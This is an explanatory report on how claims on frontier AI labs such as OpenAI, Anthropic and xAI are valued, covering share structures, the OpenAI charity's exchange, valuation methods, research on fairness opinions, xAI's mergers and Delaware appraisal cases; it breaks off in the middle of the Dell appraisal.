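# Can anyone fairly value claims on a firm whose outcomes include transformative AI?

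## Who holds claims on a frontier AI lab, and what would it mean to value one fairly?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, are companies that build the most capable AI models. A claim on a lab is a right to part of its money or to a say in its decisions. Holders include founders, staff, investors, business partners and, at OpenAI, a charity. Someone has to price a claim when its holder wants to sell or exchange it, or when an accountant needs a figure. The standard valuation methods work best on firms whose future resembles their past, but a frontier lab may go bankrupt or build transformative AI, which would change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

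The largest case so far is OpenAI, which began as a charity in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Chicago Booth Review's podcast discussion *Profit or Purpose?* (2025) explains that the earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit beyond that belonged to the charity. In October 2025 the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged this right for ordinary shares in the company. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, put the Foundation's holding at about $130 billion and said it would receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone.

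Whether that was a good exchange depends on the value of the charity's old right, which paid only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. Suppose, for illustration, that investors as a group could take $1 trillion before the charity received anything. If there is a 1 percent chance that OpenAI will distribute $11 trillion, and otherwise it never passes the cap, the charity's right is worth $100 billion on average, before any allowance for delay. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the right is worth $10 billion, and if it is 10 percent, $1 trillion. Chan Loui recalls that when she first heard of the cap, she assumed the charity would never see any money. The effort to remove the cap later changed her mind, because she inferred that people who minded a cap that high must expect to make far more than a trillion dollars.

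### The claims and their holders

Ordinary shares, or common stock, entitle their holders to an equal part, per share, of whatever the firm pays out after meeting its other obligations, and usually to a vote. Anthropic, which filed to list its shares in October 2026, has separated these two rights. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the public will be able to buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million of them. Class N shares carry the same right to payouts but almost no votes, and their holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. By the same calculation, each co-founder owns roughly 1.4 percent.

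Venture investors more often hold preferred shares. If the firm fails or sells cheaply, preferred holders typically get their money back before ordinary holders get anything; if it does well, they convert into ordinary shares. The value of these holdings can change quickly. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Amazon marked up its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Other backers hold notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and these can distort a company's reported results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traces an apparent loss of $80 billion to notes whose value rose with Anthropic's stock, even though the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of that year.

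OpenAI's investors and employees held profit participation units. *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, an Astral Codex Ten explainer by an anonymous contributor from outside the company, describes these units as a hybrid of stock and bond. Their return was capped, so it stopped growing once the investor had received a fixed multiple of the money put in. The charity held the residual claim, the right to whatever was left after all the capped claims. Since the exchange, it has owned ordinary shares and a warrant, which is a right to receive or buy further shares if a stated condition is met.

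Some claims carry votes but no economic rights, including three classes of Anthropic stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single Class F share, which a company owned by the co-founders will hold, has 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the firm, elects a majority of the board through its Class T stock. Employees other than the co-founders will get Class E shares, which vote on only a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the full filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. A valuer who only adds up expected payments must price all three classes at zero, including the Class F share.

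### Public benefit corporations and charities

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is the company that now runs OpenAI's business. Like other companies, such a firm has shareholders and may pay them profits. According to Anthropic's filing, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Chan Loui puts less weight on this duty, describing the form as permission to consider things other than profit. When one of the hosts asked what an aspirational goal actually meant, she answered, "It's good PR." The statute does impose a duty, but in Delaware only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue to enforce it, not the people outside the company whose interests the directors must weigh.

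Charity law is stricter. A charity may own a business but may not sell it for less than it is worth. Astral Codex Ten points out that without this rule, anyone who got control of a charity's board could loot the charity. Charities have no shareholders to complain, so enforcement falls to state attorneys general. For OpenAI, these are the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it operates. Chan Loui believes they could replace directors who failed in their duty, but concedes that personal penalties are unlikely to have much effect because directors carry insurance.

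A charity's board has a duty to pursue the charity's purpose as well as a duty to get full value for what it sells, and a high price satisfies only the second. OpenAI's charity existed to see that AI was developed safely and for everyone's benefit. Its board could sell control for a very large sum, do a great deal of good with the money, and still abandon that purpose. Chan Loui thinks the charity needed control over development most, and that it could have accepted less money to keep it.

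### Three ways to reach a number

Valuers mostly use three methods. Discounted cash flow, arguably the most direct measure of value, adds up forecast payments after reducing each for delay and risk. For example, a small firm might pay its owners $10 million in one year, $20 million in two years and $30 million in three, with payments then growing by 4 percent a year forever. The valuer picks a discount rate, say 15 percent, and divides each payment by 1.15 once for every year of waiting. The first three payments are then worth $8.7 million, $15.1 million and $19.7 million today, or $43.5 million in total.

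For the years after that there is a shortcut, the terminal value:

terminal value = next year's payment ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

Here that is $31.2 million ÷ (0.15 − 0.04), or about $284 million at the end of year three, which is worth $186.5 million today. The whole firm is worth $230 million, and four fifths of that comes from the years after the forecast ends. Assuming 7 percent growth instead of 4 raises the total by a third, to $307 million. As the assumed growth rate approaches 15 percent, the total goes to infinity. Nobody would propose long-run growth that high for most firms, but some backers of frontier labs expect AI to speed up the growth of the whole economy.

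The comparable-companies method doesn't use a forecast. If listed firms in the same trade sell for eight times their yearly sales, and this firm has sales of $25 million, it is worth about $200 million. The past-transactions method uses the prices buyers paid for entire firms. If they paid ten times sales, this firm is worth $250 million. That figure tends to be higher because it includes a control premium, the extra price for the power to run a firm. Frontier labs are difficult to value with either method because there are few labs to compare, and if the market has misjudged the odds of transformative AI, the prices of the comparison firms reflect the same mistake.

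Valuing warrants and residual claims also requires a way to price call options. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $60 or $160 in a year, and an option lets its holder buy at $120. The option will pay $40 in the good case and nothing in the bad one. An investor could get the same result by buying 0.4 of a share for $40, with $24 of it borrowed (ignoring interest). In the good case that stake is worth $64, which leaves $40 after repaying the debt. In the bad case it is worth $24, just enough to repay the debt. The investor has spent $16 of their own money, so the option should also cost $16. If the possible share values were instead $20 and $200, which have the same average, the same reasoning would give about $36. Greater uncertainty makes an option more valuable because the holder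 shares in the gains but doesn't have to buy when doing so would lose money. The right to all profit above a cap works the same way, with the cap in place of the $120 price. This method requires a share that people can freely buy and borrow against, which a private lab's shares largely are not.

### Which price is the fair one?

Even with the method settled, lawyers, bankers and accountants use "fair" to mean different things. Suppose a charity owns 10 percent of the small firm above and a larger shareholder wants to merge the firm into another company. The merger will bring savings worth $60 million.

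| Standard | What the valuer asks | The 10 percent holding |
|---|---|---|
| Fair value, in a Delaware appraisal | What is a proportionate share of the firm as a going concern, without gains from the merger? | $23 million |
| Fair market value | What price would a willing and informed buyer and seller agree on for this holding? | about $17 million |
| "Fair from a financial point of view" | Does the offer fall within the bank's range? | any offer from $20 million to $25 million |
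| Fair price after unfair dealing | What might honest bargaining have won? | perhaps $26 million |

An appraisal is a court case in which shareholders who reject a merger price ask a judge to set the value of their shares. The judge gives them their percentage of the whole, here a tenth of $230 million. A buyer in the open market would pay less for the same shares, since a tenth of the votes decides nothing and a private holding is hard to resell; the table assumes a discount of 25 percent. The third line describes a fairness opinion, a paid letter, usually from an investment bank, on whether a deal's terms are fair to the bank's client or its shareholders. The bank has three estimates between $200 million and $250 million for the firm, so it can approve an offer of $20.5 million for the holding, $2.5 million below what the judge would award. (Accountants have a "fair value" of their own,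 the price at which a holder could sell an asset in an orderly market, and Anthropic's notes went up by that kind of measure.)

The last line comes from cases in which a controlling shareholder stands on both sides of a deal. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court divided fairness into fair dealing and fair price. Fair dealing covers who started the transaction and when, how the parties negotiated, what the directors knew and how they came to approve it. If the controlling shareholder had concealed the $60 million of savings, a court might conclude that honest bargaining would have won the minority half of its portion of them, and add $3 million to the $23 million. Critics of OpenAI's plans objected to both the dealing and the price. The Astral Codex Ten contributor alleged that supporters of the chief executive, Sam Altman, filled the charity's board, and also called an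 early figure of $40 billion for the charity too low. Elon Musk, an early donor, then bid $97.4 billion, and the economist Luigi Zingales, a co-host of the Chicago Booth Review discussion, argued that the bid set a minimum for the price.

A worked example in Astral Codex Ten also shows why it matters who gets the gains from the deal. Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the charity's control and $100 billion free of it. A new company offers the charity 40 percent of its shares in return for OpenAI. The charity exchanges a $30 billion asset for $40 billion of stock, and the other holders get $60 billion for nothing. The charity has done well by the appraisal standard, which gives it $30 billion and none of the gain. But the $70 billion gain exists only because the charity gave up control, and the charity received a seventh of it. An ordinary seller in that position would hold out for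 more. Zingales proposed that the charity should keep all the value that existed before new investment and at least a fraction of what the investment added, but he did not know how to set the fraction. Chan Loui was unsure even which assets to count as charitable.

### What "the public's stake" can mean

The public's stake in a lab consists of the claims that someone holds for the public's benefit. These include the OpenAI Foundation's shares, the control that the Foundation and Anthropic's trust each hold for a mission, and future tax. The US federal government takes 21 percent of a company's taxable profit, which gives it something like a non-voting share in every profitable lab. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper suggested going further, with taxes on automated labor.

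Some governments also own shares outright. PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI's Potential Wealth Boom* lists a US government investment in the chipmaker Intel, agreements that give the government part of a company's revenue in return for permission to export, and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it special governance rights. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026 and that the Chinese state has backed AI firms through venture funds for more than a decade.

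In 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Roll Call (2026) gives the threshold as $200 million in annual sales and judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block company decisions. Sanders estimates the fund at $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion. A 5 percent annual dividend on the fund would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Sanders says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, since a fund with half the stock would bear half of any fall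 in value. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

The industry's own proposals would require less of it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund, with a stake for every citizen, that would hold AI companies and a broad range of other assets, according to The Decoder. AI companies would supply part of the initial money. OpenAI called its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory." By July, Altman wanted each leading AI company to give 5 percent of its equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the labs may be seeking insurance against regulation,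 Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. If so, the 5 percent would partly be payment for protection, and the public would need to know what protection it was selling. Vice President JD Vance indicated in June that the White House would support government ownership of AI stock, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration had published no details by July. Income from the government's present shareholdings has no designated use, according to Fortune's commentary.

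None of these proposals requires an appraisal. Half of a company's shares represent half of the company, whatever it turns out to be worth, and a tax on profit is due only once there is a profit. A court would have to determine a value only if it held that a compulsory transfer required compensation. OpenAI's charity, by contrast, exchanged one kind of claim for a different kind. Both had to be priced, so the charitable claim is the one that valuers have had to assess.

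## How reliable are fairness opinions, and whose interests do they serve?

A board that has to approve a price it can't easily check usually buys a fairness opinion. In the US this habit dates from *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the directors of Trans Union Corporation had breached their duty of care. They had approved a merger by relying on their own chief executive and finance officers, without consulting any outside expert on the price. Berger, Geoffroy and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Do Multiple Regulators Regulate?* that the court required directors to inform themselves about the company's sale value through a well-prepared financial analysis, which did not have to be a fairness opinion. But Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on expert advice, and the court reserved that full protection for outside opinions.

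Boards responded to the ruling by buying fairness opinions. By the early 2000s, virtually every listed company bought one before agreeing to a takeover, according to *Banker Fees and Acquisition Premia for Targets in Cash Tender Offers* (Calomiris and Hitscherich, 2005). The average price in that decade was between $500,000 and $750,000. The law professor Daniel Fischel had objected as soon as the ruling came out, as *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions* (Liu, 2015) recounts. He argued that the ruling amounted to a tax on takeovers, because a company could always find an expert to approve a price well above the market's. He expected investment banks to gain the most from it and shareholders to lose the most.

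### How a bank builds its range

The board and the bank sign an engagement letter that sets out the work and the fee. The company's managers then give the bank their forecasts, which the bank generally doesn't verify. Next, the bank chooses its valuation methods, most commonly discounted cash flow and comparable companies. Some banks also use the premiums paid in other takeovers or the value of the company's parts if sold separately. Berger and colleagues note that there is no consensus on which technique is best, and that the weight a bank gives each one is subjective.

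For the discounted cash flow, the bank also needs a discount rate. The usual formula, for a firm without debt, is:

discount rate = risk-free rate + beta × market risk premium

Beta measures how strongly the firm's value moves with the stock market. If safe government bonds pay 4 percent and investors demand an extra 6 percent for holding shares, a firm with a beta of 1.5 has a discount rate of 13 percent, and one with a beta of 2 has a rate of 16 percent. The bank can estimate a listed firm's beta from its past share prices, but for a private firm it has to use the betas of listed firms it considers similar.

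The bank then varies its assumptions to get a range. The small firm from the previous section came out at $230 million. The table gives its value under three discount rates and three rates of long-run growth.

| Discount rate | 3% growth | 4% growth | 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | $259 million | $286 million | $318 million |
| 15% | $213 million | $230 million | $251 million |
| 17% | $180 million | $192 million | $206 million |

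A banker could defend any of these nine figures. An offer of $185 million, a fifth below the central estimate, falls inside the range, and so does an offer of $315 million. Managers who want a low offer to pass can also lower their forecasts. If they cut every forecast payment by 10 percent, every value in the table falls by the same percentage, and the bottom of the range drops to $162 million.

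For a frontier lab, the range could be far wider, because a banker can't easily rule out the fast long-run growth that some backers expect. At a 15 percent discount rate, 12 percent growth would make even this small firm worth $780 million.

If the price falls within the range, the bank can call it fair. Some banks have an internal committee review the opinion first. The bank usually presents its analysis to the board, and the letter carries the date of the board's vote.

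Shareholders learn less from a fairness opinion than they might expect. The bank doesn't claim that the price is the best available, and it expresses no view on whether the company should do the deal rather than something else. It also declines to recommend that shareholders accept the deal. It takes no responsibility for the accuracy of what management told it, and it has no duty to update the opinion if circumstances change before the deal closes, unless the engagement letter requires it.

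### Bebchuk and Kahan's argument

*Fairness Opinions* (Bebchuk and Kahan, 1989) makes the fullest case against trusting these letters, and one of the earliest. It argues that banks have wide discretion over which prices to call fair and strong reasons to use it in favor of the managers who hire them.

Some of the discretion comes from the word "fair", which has several meanings, as the previous section showed. Bebchuk and Kahan add another, the highest bid in an auction. Courts had not told banks which definition to use, and banks generally didn't disclose their choice. Banks also used different tests in friendly mergers, where they asked whether a reasonable board could accept the offer, and in hostile takeovers, where they asked whether a better offer might be available. So a bank could find the same price "fair" when managers wanted to sell and "inadequate" when they didn't.

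Even with one definition, honest analysts can disagree widely. Suppose two analysts agree that a company will earn $100,000 next year. The first uses a discount rate of 8 percent, expects profits to grow by 4 percent a year, and values the company at $2.5 million. The second uses 10 percent and 2 percent and arrives at $1.25 million. An offer of $2 million would be well below the first estimate but well above the second. In one Delaware case that Bebchuk and Kahan cite, experts valued the same company at $52 and $122 a share.

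The bank that writes a fairness opinion often also advises on the deal, and it earns most of its money only if the deal closes. When two Ohio utilities merged in the 1980s, Morgan Stanley stood to receive $3.794 million if the merger went through and $350,000 if it didn't. The imbalance can be much larger now. Berger and colleagues reproduce an opinion for which the bank charged $1 million, alongside an advisory fee of about $43 million that depended on completion.

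Defenders of contingent fees reply that a bank paid a percentage of the price has a reason to push the price up. Bebchuk and Kahan tested this with an example. A bank that will earn 0.1 percent of a $100 million sale expects $100,000. Holding out for $110 million could bring it $110,000, but raises its expected fee only if the risk of killing the deal is below about 9 percent. With a 5 percent risk, the expected fee is $104,500, a gain of only $4,500. The bank must weigh that gain against the future business it could lose, since managers elsewhere will soon hear that it endangered a client's deal. A flat fee doesn't remove the problem, because a bank that blocks a merger also loses the work that the merger would have brought.

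Bebchuk and Kahan did not think a bank's concern for its reputation could keep it honest, because a bank only has to avoid opinions that it can't justify at all, and the range of justifiable prices is wide. They give the example of Dillon Read, which advised that $55 a share was a fair price for the food company Stokely-Van Camp in a management buyout. Quaker Oats later paid $77. A federal appeals court nonetheless gave weight to a Dillon Read opinion in a different case a few years afterward. Bebchuk and Kahan also expected little from internal review committees, whose job is to protect the bank's interests, including its interest in pleasing clients.

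Their remedies were fairly modest. They wanted courts to settle which definition of fairness suits which kind of deal, and banks to state which one they used. They also wanted courts to give more weight to an opinion that includes a range of values and shows how the range changes with the assumptions. Suppose reasonable values run from $50 to $90 a share and the offer is $55. A bank that doesn't have to give a range can easily call that fair. If it has to give one, it might choose $50 to $70, and the directors will notice that the offer is near the bottom. To put $55 in the middle, the bank would need assumptions that a critic could easily attack. The other remedies were for courts to discount opinions from banks with contingent fees, and for a board that wants a more independent view to hire a second bank just to write the opinion.

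Bebchuk and Kahan still wanted courts to be cautious about fairness opinions, because managers would go on choosing the banks and supplying the forecasts. But they didn't want courts to ignore the opinions, because some prices are so bad that no bank could put them inside a defensible range.

### Do shareholders lose money?

Contingent fees give banks a motive to approve bad prices, and court cases and deal documents show that banks were paid such fees, but this doesn't establish that shareholders end up with less. Calomiris and Hitscherich tested for that harm in 170 friendly cash takeovers of listed US companies, each worth more than $100 million, announced between 1994 and 2002 and later completed. If banks act on this motive, companies that paid a larger share of the fee regardless of the outcome should have obtained higher premiums over their earlier share price.

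The average premium was 59 percent in the 65 deals where the whole fee was contingent and 51 percent in the 53 deals where the fixed share of the fee was largest. The gap was not statistically significant, and it shrank to about 3 percentage points after a correction for the way a high sale price itself increases the contingent part of the fee. When Calomiris and Hitscherich controlled for other features of the company and the deal, the effect of the fixed share was close to zero. Whether the target's bank had previously worked for the buyer also made almost no difference.

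These results are good evidence about ordinary takeovers, but the sample excludes management buyouts and other deals in which insiders take a company private, where a conflict of interest seems most likely to do harm. In 102 of the 170 cases, there had been an auction or interest from several buyers, which would limit a bank's ability to help a low offer succeed. There were also few truly independent banks for comparison, since even in the group with the largest fixed share, 58 percent of the average fee was contingent.

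Calomiris and Hitscherich also question what the scarcity of unfavorable opinions proves. A banker who can't support a price will usually warn the board before the vote, and the parties then renegotiate or abandon the deal. The public never sees these refusals, so nobody knows how common they are. Liu includes a rare public opinion that an initial offer was unfair, along with one that approved the revised terms.

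Studies of buyers are less favorable to the banks. Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009) found that buyers with a fairness opinion paid lower premiums, which suggests that the opinions helped them bargain. Yet on the news of the deal, these buyers' shares did 2.3 percentage points worse than those of buyers without an opinion. Chen and Sami (2006) put the gap at 3.9 points, and Cain and Denis (2013) at 4.19. Investors may have taken the opinion as a sign that the board was worried about lawsuits. It is just as possible that boards bought opinions when the deal already looked doubtful, in which case the opinions did no harm. A simple comparison of deals with and without opinions can't separate these explanations.

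Liu tried to separate them using a stock exchange rule. A US-listed company needs shareholder approval if it increases its share count by more than 20 percent to pay for a merger, and buyers above that line are much more likely to get a fairness opinion. Deals just above and just below the line should otherwise be similar, so a difference in how investors react might be due to the opinion. In 2,768 deals from 1996 to 2011, about a third of buyers had a fairness opinion. Close to the line, opinions had a positive effect on the buyer's share price and on the combined value of the two firms.

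This design is cleverer than the earlier ones, but the same rule that prompts the opinion also gives shareholders a vote. A board that has to face its shareholders may negotiate harder or avoid a deal they would reject, so some of the measured benefit of the opinion may come from the vote. Some companies may also keep their share issue just under 20 percent to avoid the vote. The result applies only to deals near the 20 percent line, which may not resemble a small cash purchase or a merger of equals.

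Makhija and Narayanan (2007) found that target companies' shares rose less on the news of a deal when the target had a fairness opinion, and concluded that investors discount such deals. But the study's data have a serious problem. Kisgen, Qian and Song found that the commercial database the study used was incomplete and inaccurate on fairness opinions, especially those of targets. Since nearly all listed targets buy an opinion, many of the targets recorded as having none probably had one that the database missed.

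Liu instead collected the information from merger documents and looked at target companies that bought more than one opinion. The share of targets doing so rose from 7 percent early in the period to 25 percent later. Using a statistical method meant to correct for differences between companies that choose a second opinion and those that don't, Liu estimated that a second opinion raised shareholders' returns by 31 percent over about 40 trading days. That effect seems far too large for a letter alone. The estimate may reflect some other feature of the deals, such as competition between buyers.

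### Are the valuations accurate?

Cain and Denis found that valuations by the target's bank were right on average, and that contingent fees did not make them less accurate. According to Liu's summary of the study, valuations by buyers' banks were less informative. Berger and colleagues cite the same study as evidence of a common bias. The two descriptions are compatible if the bias is mainly on the buyers' side. But valuations can be right on average even if one firm is undervalued by 30 percent and the next is overvalued by 30 percent, so accuracy on average gives little assurance to the shareholders of any one company.

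It is also hard to check whether a valuation was right, because after a takeover the target no longer has a share price to compare it with. In *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations*, Shaffer got around this by finding deals that collapsed unexpectedly, usually because of regulators, after the bank's valuation had become public. He used discounted cash flow valuations of listed targets from 2006 to 2016. Among the targets whose deals collapsed, those with higher valuations later did better in the stock market, even after he allowed for the size of the premium they had lost. For completed deals, he estimated the target's value from the buyer's later performance, and the bank's valuation again helped predict that value beyond what the earlier share price could. So the banks knew something the market didn't, perhaps because they had seen private forecasts.

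Shaffer then checked whether banks adjusted their valuations to suit the agreed price. He measured how far their discount rates strayed from those that standard theory and industry practice suggest. When the agreed premium was 5 percentage points lower, banks used a discount rate that was 0.1 points higher on average. This small increase lowered a typical valuation by about 1.5 points of premium, or 30 percent of the adjustment needed to fully justify the lower price. The bias declined in later years, which Shaffer attributes to a Delaware court's criticism of Goldman Sachs in the *Southern Peru* case.

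The collapsed deals were few, and they show that banks can rank companies, which takes less skill than getting the values themselves right. The 30 percent is probably a minimum for the total bias, because it covers only the discount rate. A bank could also lower its valuation by accepting gloomier forecasts, assuming slower long-run growth or choosing cheaper comparison firms. Berger and colleagues report that Imperatore and colleagues (2021) found that a wish to reduce the risk of lawsuits partly drives valuations based on comparable companies.

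If banks skew their valuations only to a limited extent, a reader who knew about their conflicts of interest could correct for the bias. Berger and colleagues studied whether companies disclose these conflicts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires disclosure in mergers that need a shareholder vote, but its rule doesn't cover tender offers, in which the buyer asks shareholders directly for their shares. In late 2007 the brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, began requiring banks to tell client boards about conflicts in both kinds of deal, which gave tender offers their first regulator on this issue and mergers their second.

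A single regulator made disclosures more frequent and more specific. Adding a second made the first less effective, apparently because each left some of the work to the other. The two sets of rules also leave a gap, because FINRA oversees what the bank tells the board, but the company's managers write the public filing and can weaken or remove the bank's disclosure. The study measured only the quality of disclosures, not whether better ones led to better prices.

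### From listed companies to a private lab

On balance, fairness valuations of listed targets are informative but lean somewhat toward the agreed price. Assuming the same accuracy for a frontier lab would be risky. A bank valuing a listed company can see what investors are paying for its shares that day, so it knows roughly what a sensible value is, even if its own range is as wide as the one in the table above. Directors and shareholders can see the same price and notice if the bank strays too far from it. A private lab has at most the price from its latest funding round, and the investors in that round may have bought a different kind of share from the one being valued.

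The usual tests of accuracy would also miss the most important error. Suppose half of a lab's value comes from a 1 in 100 chance of an enormous payoff. A bank that ignored this chance would undervalue the lab by half, yet 99 times out of 100 later events would seem to prove it right. Bebchuk and Kahan's last defense of fairness opinions, that some prices fall outside any defensible range, is weak here too, because the range for such a lab is so wide that it excludes few prices.

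A fairness opinion may be worth more to a private company's shareholders because they have no market price to rely on. Shaffer's results give this some support, since the banks appear to learn something from their access to the company. But the shareholders would have no independent figure to help them tell a careful valuation from a convenient one. They would also usually lack the public merger documents in which listed companies have to describe their bank's conflicts of interest.

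### xAI's two mergers

Elon Musk has twice merged xAI with another company he controlled. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, for shares. IFR, a financial news service, gives the price as $45 billion and notes that the deal relieved long-standing concern about X's debts. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, again for shares. According to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026), the terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each of their own.

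In a share exchange, only the ratio of the two companies' values affects how ownership is divided. xAI was valued at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI's holders got a fifth of the combined company. Doubling both values would not have changed that share. But if SpaceX was worth $1 trillion and xAI only $125 billion, xAI's holders received a fifth of $1.125 trillion, or $225 billion, and SpaceX's holders gave away $100 billion. Such an error would matter a great deal to investors who owned only one of the companies, but not to an investor with the same percentage of both, whose loss on one holding would equal the gain on the other.

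It is hard to find out who arrived at the two values. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the deal and a memo to employees as its sources for them. Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that advised SpaceX, republished a news article that calls the numbers "largely dependent on Musk himself." TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) reports that no investment bank gave a fairness opinion and that the companies did not consult all their investors, although it warns that public information about the deal is indirect.

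In the merger agreement that SpaceX later filed, xAI's "sole director" found the merger fair to xAI's stockholders, and SpaceX's directors unanimously reached the same conclusion for SpaceX. xAI had no other director to put on an independent committee. Some of SpaceX's directors had other ties. Antonio Gracias, for example, founded Valor Equity Partners, and World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* describes more than $20 billion in lease obligations for AI equipment between Valor and companies linked to xAI.

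The absence of an opinion makes sense if boards buy them mainly for legal protection. In Delaware, a deal with a controlling shareholder on both sides often has to meet the *Weinberger* test of fair dealing and fair price, and an outside valuation is useful evidence. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) contrasts this with Nevada, where a plaintiff must plausibly allege knowing misconduct, and suggests that routing key approvals through Nevada companies can reduce the legal risk. Musk had reason to consider that risk. *SpaceX & xAI*, an analysis on the law blog The Race to the Bottom, notes that Tesla shareholders sued over Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, a solar company in which Musk also held shares, alleging that he had pushed the board into a bailout. Musk won, but only after years of litigation.

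The ratio may still have been fair. The same blog gives earlier valuations of $800 billion for SpaceX and $230 billion for xAI, which would have entitled xAI's holders to about 22 percent of the combined company. By that measure, the final terms slightly favored SpaceX. But those earlier figures are also estimates for private companies, so an investor who doubted them would learn little from the comparison.

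Later disclosures haven't settled the question either. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it listed its shares, treats both mergers as transactions between companies under common control. Accountants carry over the old book values in such cases, so they don't have to value the purchased business. Investors complained in a letter, covered in Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, that SpaceX hadn't discussed testing xAI's assets for a fall in value, despite staff departures and Musk's statement about the need to rebuild. SpaceX's share price reflects the combined company, so investors can't use it to tell whether xAI was worth a fifth of the total.

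The procedure has been stricter for a possible merger of SpaceX with Tesla, which has outside shareholders and a market price. Chittum (2026) reports in *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn't Elon Musk* that in October 2026 both companies had special committees of independent directors studying the idea. Musk called himself a "conflicted party" and was on neither committee. He said the deal would need the support of a majority of all Tesla shares, so shares that aren't voted would count against it. That is a real obstacle, but Musk controls roughly 20 percent of Tesla's votes, and if his own shares count toward the majority, he would need the holders of only about three eighths of the rest.

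## When courts set a value, how far apart are the experts?

A fairness opinion only has to satisfy the board that pays for it. In an appraisal case, each side hires its own expert, the other side's lawyers challenge that expert's valuation, and a judge sets one value. Many of these cases are heard in the Delaware Court of Chancery because most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. In two of the court's best-known appraisals, both of listed companies, one expert's value was more than twice the other's.

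### How an appraisal works

Shareholders usually have a right to appraisal when a merger pays them cash, but not when they exchange listed shares for other listed shares. To keep the right, a shareholder must demand appraisal in writing, not vote for the deal, hold the shares until it closes, and make sure that someone files a petition within 120 days. The fund manager T. Rowe Price publicly opposed the 2013 buyout of the computer maker Dell but voted for it by mistake. The judge ruled that it had therefore lost its right to appraisal, and it paid its clients $194 million in compensation.

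Since 2016, holders of listed shares have generally needed more than $1 million of stock, or more than 1 percent of the class, for an appraisal case to proceed. Holders in private companies face no such minimum, but many of them have no appraisal right. In *Manti Holdings v. Authentix* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed sophisticated investors to waive appraisal by contract, and venture-backed companies often ask for such a waiver.

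Travis Laster, one of the court's vice chancellors, set out the rules for finding fair value in *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III v. FairXchange* (2024). The judge must value the company as of the day the merger closes, based on the business plan it had then. The judge must also leave out gains from the merger, including synergies, which are the savings and extra sales a buyer expects from combining two firms. If a buyer pays $100 a share and $12 of that is the seller's portion of the synergies, the fair value is $88.

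Each expert writes a report, answers the other side's questions under oath before trial, and then testifies. Each side must prove its own number. An appraisal judge who believes neither expert still has to set a value, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit a plaintiff who fails to prove a loss gets nothing.

The company also owes interest from the closing date until it pays. Unless the judge finds good cause for a different rate, interest accrues at 5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's discount rate, compounded quarterly. With a discount rate of 4 percent, an award of $10 million grows to about $13.1 million in three years. This interest made appraisal attractive to hedge funds even when they expected to win little more than the deal price, so the 2016 changes to the law let companies pay part of the money early and stop the interest on that part. Delaware's March 2025 law, which made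 it easier for deals with controlling shareholders to avoid the *Weinberger* fairness test, did not change appraisal.

### Dell

Dell's founder, Michael Dell, and the investment firm Silver Lake bought the company in October 2013 for $13.75 a share, or about $25 billion. Both sides' experts used discounted cash flow analysis to value the shares. The finance professor Bradford Cornell, the dissenting shareholders' expert, arrived at $28.61 a share, while the economist Glenn Hubbard, Dell's expert, arrived at $12.68. The difference was about $28 billion for the whole company, more than the buyers had paid for it.

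The experts disagreed about nearly every input. They differed on how much of its planned cost savings Dell would achieve, which would affect its future profits. They also differed on long-run growth, the discount rate, the tax rate in later years, and how much of Dell's cash was available to shareholders.

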